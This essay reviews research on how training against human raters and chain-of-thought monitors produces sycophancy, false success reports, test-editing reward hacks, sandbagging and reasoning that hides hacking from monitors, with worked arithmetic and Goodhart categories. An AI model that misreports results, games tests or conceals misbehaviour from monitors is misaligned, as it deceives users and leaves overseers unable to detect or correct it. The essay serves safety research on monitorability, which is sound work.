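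Williams and colleagues took a small Llama 3 model that already had safety training and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. Users could not see the error and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned it, so the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In another task, the model acted as a therapist, and users told it they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or commit theft. Users gave good ratings when the model encouraged them, and it learned to do so.

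The researchers then made only some of the therapy users exploitable in this way. Even when those users were just 2% of the population, the model learned to recognise them and behave harmfully with them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. These tests average over ordinary prompts, on which the model rarely behaved harmfully.

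Adding ordinary safety data to the training did little to prevent the harm, even when it made up 75% of the total. The researchers also had a second model filter out conversations it judged harmful. This often reduced the problem, but in the booking task subtler manipulation replaced the false reports.

These were small models from 2024, and the simulated users were deliberately easy to exploit. Williams and colleagues ran no experiments with real people and cited Wen and colleagues' study to make their results more credible. They called that study a conservative estimate of what user feedback might do, reasoning that annotators should be harder to exploit than users. That argument is much weaker after the re-examination. Micah Carroll is an author of both the manipulation study and the re-examination, so his doubts about Wen and colleagues' evidence weaken support for his own earlier work.

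### The GPT-4o update

One case comes from a commercial product rather than a simulation. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes, including updates to memory and newer data, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Tests of the finished model mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy and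 decided to trust the favourable results.

In *Lecture 9* of his RLHF course, Lambert treats the episode as over-optimisation. He writes that the user-feedback signal overpowered the main rewards, and suggests that reinforcement learning tends to raise whichever objective is easiest to raise. OpenAI is more cautious, calling its explanation an early assessment and saying that each change "may have played a part". It did not publish a test that removed only the user-feedback reward, so how much that reward contributed is unknown.

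The GPT-4o case is strong evidence that real users' approval can rise while a model gets worse by its developer's own standards, but weaker evidence that feedback makes models better at passing off wrong answers as right. A user can recognise flattery and enjoy it anyway, whereas the raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment were paid to find errors and missed them. The problem was also easy to see once enough people used the model, and OpenAI reversed the update within days.

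### Who counts as a user?

The line between users and annotators is less clear in practice than this dispute suggests. The general reward model in Wen and colleagues' experiment, the one Chandna and colleagues examined, learned from Chatbot Arena votes. Users cast those votes on answers to their own prompts. However, the model had no way to adapt to a particular voter.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared Arena votes with two other collections of human judgements. They used a language model to score how far each answer agreed with the user. They then took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the answer that agreed more, and subtracted the share in which they preferred the one that agreed less. A positive result means that people leaned towards agreement.

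| Collection | Who judged the answers | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers asked to judge as if they had written the request | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of the website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators from five countries, in a project on diverse values | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

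Across all claims, the crowdworkers leaned slightly further towards agreement than the Arena users. Much of that agreement was appropriate, because the user was right. But when a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the Arena users showed by far the strongest preference of any group for the more agreeable answer. As the stakes rose from low to high, the crowdworkers' lean towards agreement also shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 points, while the Arena users' lean grew from 7.8 to 16.3.

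The three collections differ in their prompts and answers as well as their judges, so the gaps can't be attributed to the judges alone. But the gaps do suggest that reward models trained on human feedback can learn quite different errors depending on who gave the feedback and what they were asked to judge.

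## What happens when a monitor's verdict is put into the reward?

In 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested what a model learns when it can earn reward from an automated monitor's mistakes (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*). They first used a monitor only to watch a model during training, then trained a different model to avoid the monitor's flags.

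### Watching without a penalty

The monitored model was OpenAI's most advanced at the time, a reasoning model from the same family as o1 and o3-mini. It worked as a coding agent, reading and editing the files of a software project over many steps, and earned reward when the project's unit tests passed. During training it found two hacks that worked on nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other caused tests to be skipped. Training reinforced both until they were widespread.

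The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model, prompted to look for signs of hacking. The researchers compared a version that read only the agent's actions and final outputs with one that also read its chain of thought. Both hacks left recognisable strings in the code, so the researchers could find them afterwards with a simple text search and use that independent record to measure recall.

| What the monitor read | Recall, early exit | Recall, skipped tests | Recall, both hacks | Precision, both hacks |
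|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Chain of thought, actions and outputs | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Access to the reasoning cut the share of missed hacks from 40% to 5%. Precision here is the share of the monitor's flags that the text search confirmed. It understates how often the flags were correct, because the monitor looked for any misbehaviour and the search recognised only two kinds. The second monitor's slightly lower precision therefore doesn't show that it raised more false alarms.

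The 95% recall was measured on two hacks that were easy to find once somebody knew what to look for. Recall could be much lower on hacks that nobody has identified. Baker and colleagues say they found few hacks in programming tasks that the monitor had not flagged, but they describe this as anecdotal.

The monitor was still useful. It caught rarer hacks that worked only on particular problems. It also flagged the skipped tests before the staff noticed them, and the early exits at about the same time as the staff did. The researchers then fixed the bugs that made these two hacks possible, and both quickly declined. The flags had led people to repair the tasks but had not entered the model's reward.

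### Adding the verdict to the reward

The second experiment used a less advanced model and deliberately vulnerable tasks. The model could edit the unit tests and the testing software, although its instructions told it not to. A solution counted as cheating if it passed every test as submitted but failed at least one after the researchers undid the model's changes to the tests. This measure missed other kinds of cheating, such as writing the expected answers directly into the program, but inspection showed that editing the tests was the exploit the model learned most easily.

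GPT-4o was again the monitor, but this time it read only the chain of thought. The researchers first trained a baseline model that was rewarded only for passing the tests. The model cheated more and more as training went on. Although the monitor didn't change, its recall rose to almost perfect by the halfway point because the model stated its plan to hack more often.

A second model earned reward only if the tests passed and the monitor did not flag its reasoning. It solved more tasks honestly than the baseline throughout training and cheated less overall. But it still cheated often, and the monitor's recall fell to near zero. Baker and colleagues call this obfuscated reward hacking, meaning that the model keeps reward hacking but its chain of thought no longer reveals it.

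A simplified version of the reward rule shows how both results can occur together. Suppose that a success is worth 1, that flagged cheats and honest failures are both worth 0, and that cheating always passes the tests. If c is the monitor's recall, q is the model's chance of solving the task honestly and f is the false alarm rate, then:

average reward for cheating = 1 − c

average reward for honest work = q(1 − f)

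Suppose the monitor catches 95% of cheating (c), the model has a 30% chance of solving a task honestly (q), and the monitor wrongly flags 2% of honest solutions (f). Cheating then receives an average reward of 0.05 and honest work about 0.29, so training favours honest work. If recall (c) falls to 20%, the average reward for cheating rises to 0.80. When the model has no chance of solving a task honestly, cheating receives more reward on average at any recall below 100%, because a flagged cheat scores no lower than an honest failure. Other experiments, including those of Wong and colleagues, vary the monitor's quality and the size of the penalty.

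### The early gain and the alternative of filtering

A monitor can also screen a model's work after training. In a method called rejection sampling, the developer discards any solution the monitor flags and generates another. Baker and colleagues applied this filter to both models at various stages of training, allowing up to 32 attempts per task.

Early in training, the penalised model produced more honest solutions than the filtered baseline, and cheats made up the same low share of both models' results. About a quarter of the way through, the penalised model's cheating began to rise quickly, while the filtered baseline's remained low. Filtering the penalised model's results made almost no difference, because by then the monitor flagged few of them.

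By the middle of training, the filtered baseline often used up all 32 attempts without producing anything the monitor would accept. If each attempt has a chance u of acceptance, the chance that all 32 fail is (1 − u)³², which is about 19% when u is 5% and 52% when u is 2%. Frequent failure therefore suggests that acceptable attempts had become rare on many tasks. Repeated failures use a lot of compute, but they show the developer that something is wrong. The developer had no such sign with the penalised model, because it could always produce a solution that the monitor accepted.

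Filtering out the attempts that a monitor flags still lets through the hacks it misses. Suppose a model hacks on 80 of 100 attempts, and the monitor catches 98% of hacks and wrongly flags 2% of honest attempts. About two hacks and 20 honest attempts pass the filter. Those proportions stay the same unless the model changes. Reinforcement learning can change them by changing the model, and Baker and colleagues point out that the balance may shift towards good or bad behaviour depending on which is easier to learn and earns more reward.

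### Why the developer could not see the change

Suppose the baseline model cheats on 60 of 100 tasks and the monitor flags 59 of those cheats. After training with the penalty, the model cheats on 30 tasks and the monitor flags one. Cheating has halved, but a developer who sees only the number of flags fall from 59 to one could easily conclude that training has almost eliminated it.

Baker and colleagues could see the difference because they had built the vulnerability themselves and could restore the original tests. A developer with a similar measure for every task could stop training before concealment began and keep the early benefit. Most tasks have no such measure, and the need for one grows as tasks and hacks become more complicated. A developer who had one might also prefer to reward the model directly for honest success, but the model might then exploit flaws in the measure.

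They advise leaving the chain of thought out of the reward and keeping it for monitoring. They call the drawback a "monitorability tax", because the developer may have to accept a somewhat less capable model or spend more to run it.

### What the experiment can't tell us about stronger monitors

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that hacks this simple could go undetected only because the monitor read the model's reasoning and not its actions. They restricted it deliberately, to study pressure on the chain of thought in isolation. The near-zero recall therefore applies to the restricted monitor. A developer would normally let the monitor read everything, including the edits to the tests, and such a monitor would probably have caught many of the same cheats.

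More complicated hacks may also be harder to carry out without open reasoning. The researchers expect this protection to weaken as models can do more without written reasoning, but the experiment did not test that. The experiment shows that a penalty can produce concealment on realistic coding tasks, but gives little basis for estimating how often this would happen in a commercial system.

A weaker pressure to evade the monitor may exist even when its verdict never enters the reward. If developers fix only the vulnerabilities the monitor flags, hacks it misses can keep earning reward. Baker and colleagues fixed vulnerabilities this way during the first experiment. They raised this concern but found no evidence of the effect.

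### Penalising only the final output

Training can make a model's reasoning less revealing even if the monitor sees only the output and nothing in the reward depends on the reasoning. Drori and colleagues reported this in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (ICLR 2026) and proposed two mechanisms for it.

A model that learns to make its outputs look safe may generalise and start making its reasoning look safe as well, because the same parameters produce both.

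The second comes from the way reinforcement learning assigns credit. A common form of the training update is:

update ∝ A · ∇[log π(reasoning) + log π(output | reasoning)]

Here π is the model's probability of writing the text, and A is the advantage, the amount by which an attempt's reward exceeds the average for the same task. ∇ is the direction to adjust the parameters to make that text more likely. A penalty on the output lowers A, which multiplies both terms. The update therefore makes both the output and the reasoning less likely, even though the monitor never read the reasoning.

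Suppose a monitor flags 60% of outputs that follow reasoning with an explicit plan to hack, and 20% of outputs that follow other reasoning. If each flag subtracts 1 point from the reward, the average penalty is 0.4 points larger after explicit plans. Unless explicit plans increase the rest of the reward by at least that much, training will make them rarer. This requires only that the model's reasoning influence its output, which is the purpose of a chain of thought.

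Drori and colleagues also tested a remedy for each mechanism. "Mind and face" uses separate models for the reasoning and the output, so that changes to the output model do not alter the reasoning model. "Reward targeting" keeps the output penalty out of the update to the reasoning. They report that their remedies gave a Pareto improvement over regular training, with a gain in monitorability or task performance and no loss in either. However, using two models adds engineering work.

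This result makes a policy of never grading the chain of thought less reassuring. The policy removes direct pressure on the reasoning, but any penalty on outputs can still affect it.

### Concealment on tasks outside the training set

*Chain-of-Thought Obfuscation Learned from Output Supervision Can Generalise to Unseen Tasks* (Hadida, Bhanji and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this concealment carries over to tasks the model never trained on. If it does, a penalty in one part of training could make a monitor less effective on other tasks.

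The study used multiple-choice questions with extra information that the instructions told the model to ignore. Across four sets of questions, this information was a leaked but incorrect grade for each answer, the user's own opinion, the results of a few inadequate tests of a program, or the offer of a benefit to the user for an immoral choice. The reward favoured the answer that the information pointed to, so following the information counted as reward hacking.

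A language model overseer penalized text that revealed the hack. In some runs it judged the chain of thought, and in others only the summary that followed. The researchers trained on three of the four sets plus 800 ordinary questions and tested on the fourth, holding out each set in turn and using four random seeds. In a further test, never used in training, users stated false and dangerous medical beliefs. The models were two versions of Qwen3, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

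When the penalty applied to the chain of thought, the models hacked at close to the maximum rate on the training tasks, but the monitor flagged almost none of their reasoning. They also hacked on unseen tasks, including the medical questions, and the monitor rarely detected it. Concealment also carried over when the penalty applied only to the summary. In one medical example, the model agreed with the user and chose essential oils over the correct first aid for a burn.

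The size of the carry-over is less certain, because the published graphs show the clearest examples from four runs, and a typical run may show less. The researchers checked whether the models had only learned to respond to the special formatting around the extra information. When they put the same information into ordinary prose, the concealment still carried over, but less strongly. For the larger model, it appeared clearly on two of the four held-out sets.

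The tasks also made concealment easier. A model can follow a leaked grade without any written reasoning, so it can leave the grade out of its chain of thought and still use it. The experiments do not establish whether models would also conceal misbehaviour on unfamiliar tasks where the misbehaviour itself takes several steps of planning. The summary penalty was also stricter than the penalty on the reasoning, so the two conditions can't show which kind of supervision does more damage under the same pressure.

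### Low recall without any penalty

A monitor can perform badly even on a model that was never penalised for being caught. The monitor in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* flagged only 18% of hacking attempts, and the researchers had trained the models on flawed rewards with no monitor in the training. One reward favoured answers that exceeded the requested length, another favoured one company's model when judging two equally good answers, and a third went to programs that passed some but not all of their tests.

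The researchers trained matching control models on the correct rewards. On average, the models trained on flawed rewards hacked on 87% of attempts and the controls hacked on 5%, so the flawed rewards caused most of the hacking. A stronger monitor improved detection only modestly.

Low recall after training is therefore not enough to show that a model learned to evade a monitor. Baker and colleagues' baseline makes their case much stronger, because a model trained on the same tasks without the penalty learned to cheat and still revealed the cheating in its reasoning. We can reasonably attribute the difference between the two models to the penalty.

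The same study also tried to restore detection by having a language model infer what the flawed reward favoured, then training the models to mention it in their reasoning. Recall rose from 18% to 85% on average, but the models still hacked on 79% of attempts. False alarms also increased, including on the correctly trained controls. The penalty in Baker and colleagues' experiment had almost the opposite effect, reducing misbehaviour but causing detection to collapse. A developer who intends to find and fix the flawed reward may prefer the outcome with more hacking, because the evidence remains visible.

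### Accidental grading in commercial models

OpenAI's stated policy is to avoid strong optimisation pressure on chains of thought, according to *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Keeping to such a policy has proved difficult. Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed chains of thought to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, discusses the disclosure in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

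An error of that size should have been easy to find, because a random sample of 100 episodes would include at least one affected episode 99.98% of the time. An earlier error in Opus 4.6 would have been much harder to catch by sampling. It affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so a sample of 100 would include an affected episode less than 1% of the time.

Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem, but OpenAI later found that it had made a similar mistake. In some training runs, including some for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the language models that did the grading had also seen the reasoning. OpenAI reported no clear loss of monitorability. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the trained models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training.

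Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly accepts OpenAI's analysis. The reviewer writes that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern raised by the accident. The evidence makes a large effect unlikely, but these tests could miss a narrow one. The reviewer gives the example of a model that mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected attempts and gets a lower score each time. Over training, the model might stop mentioning those goals while its reasoning about everything else stayed as revealing as before. The reviewer estimates a chance of about 3% that the training suppressed something of this kind.

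The affected graders handled 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so this scenario would involve only 0.0015% of them. (The review's multiplication gives a figure ten times higher.) Even a very small share could matter, because commercial training runs are so large that the affected part may be bigger than a typical research experiment. OpenAI ran experiments to address this, and all but one had more affected samples than any of its released models. Redwood Research finds this convincing for the properties that OpenAI tested, but notes that rare admissions of misaligned goals may respond differently to training.

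These accidents put weaker pressure on the models than Baker and colleagues' experiment did. In that experiment, a flagged attempt earned no reward. In OpenAI's case, access to the reasoning barely changed the graders' scores. The review suggests that penalties on outputs, of the kind Drori and colleagues studied, could plausibly have a larger effect than the accidental grading.

OpenAI intends to publish monitorability results with new reasoning models for as long as the chain of thought remains an important part of its safety strategy. Its score is roughly the monitor's recall multiplied by the share of honest work the monitor leaves unflagged, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. Tracking the score over time could reveal a gradual loss of monitorability, but it can also give a false alarm. Guan and colleagues describe an apparent drop, late in one training run, on a test of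 sandbagging (deliberate underperformance by a model).

For each problem, the test compared 30 answers given with a prompt meant to induce sandbagging and 30 given without it. Late in training the prompt had almost stopped working, so many of the remaining differences were due to chance, and the score penalised the monitor for missing sandbagging that had not happened. The researchers now use 60% of the answers to decide whether the prompt had an effect and the rest to calculate the score. From about step 600 onwards, fewer than 10% of the problems qualified, which was too few for OpenAI to report a score.

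## Are both cases adversarial Goodhart?

After training, human raters approved more of the models' answers in one case, and a monitor flagged less of the models' reasoning in the other, but in neither case had the work improved to match. Goodhart's law covers both results, but it also covers failures that involve no exploitation, such as a lucky candidate coming top in an exam. The term "adversarial Goodhart" applies only when a measure fails because the agent being measured works to exploit it. Researchers disagree about what must happen inside a model for the term to apply.

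### Four ways for a measure to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as the collapse, under optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. The paper calls whoever uses the proxy the regulator. In model training, the regulator is the developer.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for noise that happens to raise the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but a team picked this way will be less exceptional in ability than in height.

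In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. For example, wind gauges may read too low in winds beyond their design limits, so readings that predict damage in ordinary weather can fail to predict it in a storm.

Causal Goodhart happens when the regulator's intervention breaks the link between the metric and the goal. Someone might use a model of wind speeds to choose a site for windmills, then build so many that they slow the wind and make the model wrong.

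In adversarial Goodhart, the collapse is caused by an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's. The usual example, which may be a legend, is that the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the adversarial kind in two. In adversarial misalignment, an agent already has a goal of its own, and acts on it knowing that the regulator will later select on the metric. In a cobra effect, the regulator creates the problem by offering an incentive, which adds the metric to whatever the agent wanted before:

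agent's new goal = agent's original goal + regulator's metric

Training on an overseer's verdicts looks much more like a cobra effect, because the developer supplies the reward. The equation applies even if the model had no earlier goal. In that case the original goal is zero and the new goal is the metric, which still differs from what the developer wants.

Adversarial Goodhart has no mechanism of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant say that agents cause these failures through the other three kinds. In one of their examples, a teacher changes pupils' grades, which makes the grades useless as a measure of learning. They class this as causal Goodhart if the teacher is the regulator, but as adversarial if the teacher is an agent answering to somebody else. "Adversarial" therefore describes who caused the failure and the other labels describe how, so a result can be both extremal and adversarial.

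### A stricter standard from 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, applied these four categories to RLHF. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they treated the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's preferences and optimised language models against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

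They expected extremal Goodhart to explain most of the fall. For example, if longer answers are always better in a reward model's training data, the reward model may keep favouring length well past the point where it helps. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when the policy "actively manipulates the proxy". They did not expect to see it, because they thought their models were too weak to carry out adversarial strategies. They also warned that the trends they had measured might break down once models were powerful enough to do so.

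It is doubtful that the models in Wen and colleagues' rater study meet that standard. They had about 7 billion parameters, and the larger of the two policies that Gao and colleagues tested had 6 billion. Size is only a rough guide to ability, and Wen and colleagues' models were newer, but the difference in size is too small to suggest that they could manipulate an overseer when Gao and colleagues' models could not.

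The 2022 experiment also could not have detected models misleading people, because it treated the gold model's scores as the truth. A policy could exploit only the difference between the small reward model and the gold one. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, since real raters sometimes prefer an answer that only appears to be what they want. The rater false positive rate measures this kind of error.

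### A definition without intent

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) instead defines deception by its effect on the overseer. In its setup, a person sees only part of what an AI system did, forms a belief about the rest, and judges the system on that belief. Whatever the system does has a true return, which is its total value to the person, and an estimated return, which is the value the person expects given what they saw.

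When the estimate for some attempt is higher than the truth, the difference is the overestimation error, and when it is lower, the difference is the underestimation error. Averaged over everything a policy does, these give:

estimate = true return + average overestimation − average underestimation

This is only bookkeeping, so it holds for any policy and any overseer. Lang and colleagues use it to define two failures, each relative to a reference policy:

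- A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation and its estimate are both higher than the reference policy's.
- A policy shows overjustification if its average underestimation and its true return are both lower than the reference policy's.

Overjustification is the less familiar failure. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. A 15-minute account of last week's work would leave time to plan the next steps. A student who spends the whole hour on that account leaves the adviser better informed but gets less out of the meeting.

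An invented example shows both failures in numbers.

| Policy | True return | Overestimation | Underestimation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| C | 9.5 | 0 | 0 | 9.5 |

Policy A is the best, but training on the estimate picks B. Relative to A, B shows deceptive inflation, because its overestimation is 5 instead of 0 and its estimate is 10 instead of 9. If B were unavailable, training would pick C, which shows overjustification because it gives up half a point of true return to make its good work visible.

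The central theorem in the paper is that one of the two failures must occur whenever training on the estimate leads to the wrong policy. Let A be a policy that is optimal for the truth but not for the estimate, and B one that is optimal for the estimate but not for the truth. Then:

1. estimate(B) > estimate(A)
2. true(B) < true(A)
3. So estimate(B) − true(B) > estimate(A) − true(A)
4. So over(B) − under(B) > over(A) − under(A)

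Line 4 can hold only if B has more overestimation than A, less underestimation, or both. It is deceptive inflation if B has more overestimation and line 1 holds, and overjustification if B has less underestimation and line 2 holds.

Lang and colleagues need further assumptions to show that RLHF maximises the estimate. The person's choices must follow the same sigmoid rule that developers use to fit reward models, the supply of comparisons must be unlimited, and the same events must always produce the same observations. The theorem also covers only fully optimal policies, whereas real training stops earlier and penalises drift from the initial model. It shows which way training pushes a model, but not how quickly the model will respond.

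They tested the idea in a small simulation of an agent installing software. The agent could install software in a way that kept any error messages out of the log, and the simulated person saw only the log. When the log had no entry for the installation, the person had to guess whether the agent had skipped it or had tried, failed and hidden the errors. If the person was not suspicious enough, the agent learned to hide errors through RLHF. The agent switched between hiding errors and installing openly at the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

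If the overseer knew exactly which policy they were judging and reasoned perfectly about it, their overestimates and underestimates would cancel on average, however little they saw. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, but it helps show that the problem comes from judging one policy with expectations that suit another.

### Raters and monitors in the same terms

When answers are either right or wrong, average overestimation is the share of all outputs that are wrong but approved, and average underestimation is the share that are right but rejected. The overseer's estimate is the approval rate, so overestimation minus underestimation equals the approval rate minus the share of outputs that are correct. The two errors add up to the rater error rate. The changes in these rates published by Wen and colleagues therefore let us calculate the change in each error.

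If correctness did not change, wrong-but-approved outputs grew by 10.8 points with the task-specific reward, 8.4 with the general reward and about 14 for programs. Under the same assumption, right-but-rejected outputs rose by 4.8 points with the task-specific reward, fell by 1.0 with the general reward and stayed level for programs. Each point by which correctness rose would lower the wrong-but-approved figures by half a point and raise the right-but-rejected figures by half a point. Overestimation and approval both rose in all three setups, which is deceptive inflation relative to the initial model.

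With the task-specific reward, the raters' error rate passed 50%, so the statistical relationship between approval and correctness reversed, and approval became evidence that the answer was wrong.

These calculations use the initial model as the reference, whereas Lang and colleagues use the policy with the highest true return. Scott Emmons, a co-author, told Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* that the team had considered letting readers choose any reference policy, but decided against it because the choice changes the meaning of the definition so much. Their own choice also has odd consequences, since a policy that misleads people does not count as deceptive if the best policy would mislead them more. With the initial model as the reference, the four-line argument still works whenever approval rises and true performance falls. If both rise, the overseer may simply have stopped undervaluing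 good work.

Lang and colleagues wrote about human feedback, but the arithmetic works just as well for a monitor whose flags carry a penalty. Let T be the average reward for the task, P the penalty for a flag, h the share of attempts that involve misbehaviour, c the monitor's recall and f its false alarm rate. A perfect monitor would flag every case of misbehaviour and nothing else, so the reward under a perfect monitor can serve as the true return:

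training reward = T − P · [c·h + f·(1 − h)]

true return = T − P · h

overestimation = P · h · (1 − c)

underestimation = P · f · (1 − h)

Missed misbehaviour counts as overestimation, and false alarms count as underestimation. This treatment assumes that P is at least as large as the reward from a hack. If P were smaller, hacking would yield a net gain in reward even under a perfect monitor.

In the earlier example, the unpenalised model cheats on 60 of 100 tasks (59 of them flagged) and the penalised model cheats on 30 (one flagged). If P is 1, false alarms are ignored and both models earn the same task reward, the penalised model's true return is 0.30 higher because it cheats less, and its training reward is 0.58 higher. The remaining 0.28 is extra overestimation, which rises from 0.01 to 0.29. The penalised model therefore shows deceptive inflation relative to the unpenalised one even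 though it behaves better. Baker and colleagues' experiment had this pattern, unlike the rater study, where true performance hardly changed.

Overjustification could happen with monitors as well. A model might avoid a legitimate method because it tends to set off false alarms, and do the job more slowly or less well. Underestimation and the true return would both fall. A developer who tracked only flags and recall would not see the drop in return.

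### Does an adversary need a goal of its own?

The definition of adversarial Goodhart supports requiring a goal. Manheim and Garrabrant write of an agent with different goals, and in their account of adversarial misalignment the agent acts on knowledge of what the regulator will do. Without such a requirement, the label would apply to nearly every failure of reinforcement learning, because the policy always produces the outputs on which the measure fails. The summarising model from 2017 that scored well with barely readable text would count as an adversary. So would the question-answering model, which was given too little of each story to detect that its answers were wrong.

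A goal of avoiding detection would also change how a model is likely to behave later. If the model has only picked up habits that one overseer rewards, those habits may not work on a different overseer. A model trying to avoid detection could adjust to the new overseer, or behave differently when it had reason to think nobody was checking. Developers would need different safeguards in the two cases.

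Emmons takes the opposite view, at least about the word "deception". He told Filan that the team deliberately chose a definition "agnostic to the agent's internal mental processes". Under this definition, a system counts as deceptive if it learns by trial and error to give people worse beliefs and gains by doing so, whether or not it can represent anyone's beliefs.

Not every misunderstanding counts as deception under this definition. Emmons discusses a robot that opens a refrigerator door in front of a person who then somehow concludes that it has cleaned the whole house. He thinks the definition matches ordinary intuitions best for behaviour that came out of an optimisation process. The false belief is an accident if the robot opens the door for some unrelated reason, but if training kept the door-opening because it earned more approval, the false belief is the reason the behaviour exists.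 In the same way, a stick insect's shape fools birds without the insect having any plan, because fooling birds helped its ancestors survive.

*Embedded Agency* offers support for both views. It describes adversarial Goodhart as agents making a proxy worse "by intelligently manipulating it", which seems to require intelligence and perhaps intent. But it also argues that any large and rich enough set of possibilities must contain some that implement adversarial strategies. A developer who searches that set for high scores can find one of these even if nobody wanted an adversary.

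Which view is more useful depends on the prediction. If an overseer makes systematic errors and training can find them, training on its verdicts should make those verdicts less reliable. Both sets of experiments support this prediction, although faults in the rater study limit what we can conclude from it about ordinary training. Predicting that a model will seek out the weaknesses of an overseer it has never encountered requires a stronger assumption, which neither set of experiments establishes. Both cases are cobra effects in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms if a trained policy counts as an agent. Neither has been shown to meet Gao and colleagues' standard of active manipulation.

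### Could noise explain the results?

On a purely regressional reading, the overseer's errors are random and training just favours lucky outputs. Gao and colleagues work out what this would look like if quality and noise were independent and both followed a normal distribution. For every point that the proxy rises, expected quality rises by:

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If quality and noise have equal variance, half of every apparent gain is real. Quality always rises with the proxy in this model, but the gold score eventually fell, so Gao and colleagues infer that either the noise was different or another kind of Goodhart was involved.

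Wen and colleagues' reading-comprehension results fit this formula surprisingly well. Because so much of each story was missing, very little of the variation in the model's answers was related to the truth, so the variance of quality was close to zero. The formula then predicts almost no improvement in correctness, which is what happened. But it can't explain why people approved more of the answers, because raters would not share the reward model's random errors.

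Noise explains the monitor results even less well. If the monitor missed hacks purely at random, training would not have changed its chance of catching one, so its recall would not have collapsed.

A fall in true quality does not prove that there is an adversary, either. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study cases in which the error depends on the goal. They call a case benign when the goal keeps rising without limit as the proxy does, even though the correlation between goal and proxy fades to zero among the highest scores. This happens when the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error.

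In their other case, the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. Large errors are also more likely when the goal is low. As the threshold m for selecting proxy scores rises, the expected goal among the selected cases falls towards zero, its minimum, in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b means a thinner tail. With b = 3, doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter. The earlier *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly finds that the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores when the error has a thicker power-law tail than the goal.

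The mathematics includes no agent, and Majka and El-Mhamdi leave malicious players to future work. Their result weakens any argument that infers from a worse true score alone that the model manipulated the measure. It applies most naturally to reward models, whose scores have no upper limit. A rater's approval and a monitor's flag are yes-or-no verdicts, so no single error can be extremely large, and the damage depends on which outputs the rater or monitor misjudges.

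### Extremal and causal readings

The extremal reading fits much better. Raters' habits of judgement may work well enough on ordinary writing, where an argument with plausible quotations is more often right than one without. Training then produced arguments unlike the ones for which those habits had been reliable. Similarly, the monitor had excellent recall on a model that stated its plans to hack, but training with the penalty produced a different kind of reasoning. In both cases the overseer's expectations suited an earlier policy, and Lang and colleagues also attribute the error to such expectations.

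Both cases can also be read as causal Goodhart. In an example from Gao and colleagues, being informative makes answers both longer and better. A reward model may learn to favour length, and training then makes answers longer without making them better. Similarly, a person who has found the right answer can usually quote the passage that supports it, but rewarding apt quotations directly produces more of them whether or not the answer is right. With a monitor, misbehaviour produces the text that reveals it, and penalising that text can change the text without changing the misbehaviour.

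Both readings are compatible with the adversarial one, because agents cause adversarial failures through these same mechanisms. It is still unclear whether the model contributes anything to these failures beyond being what training changes.

### Evidence that would separate the readings

In best-of-n sampling, a developer selects outputs instead of training on them, drawing n answers from an unchanged model and keeping the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues did this with up to 60,000 answers per prompt and found that the relationship between proxy and gold scores was broadly similar to the one under reinforcement learning. Because the model never changes, it can't have learned a strategy, so any effect that best-of-n reproduces can be explained without an adversary. To test this with human raters, researchers could show people the highest-scoring of many answers from the initial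 model. If the false positive rate rose as much as it did after training, selection among existing answers would be enough to explain the increase.

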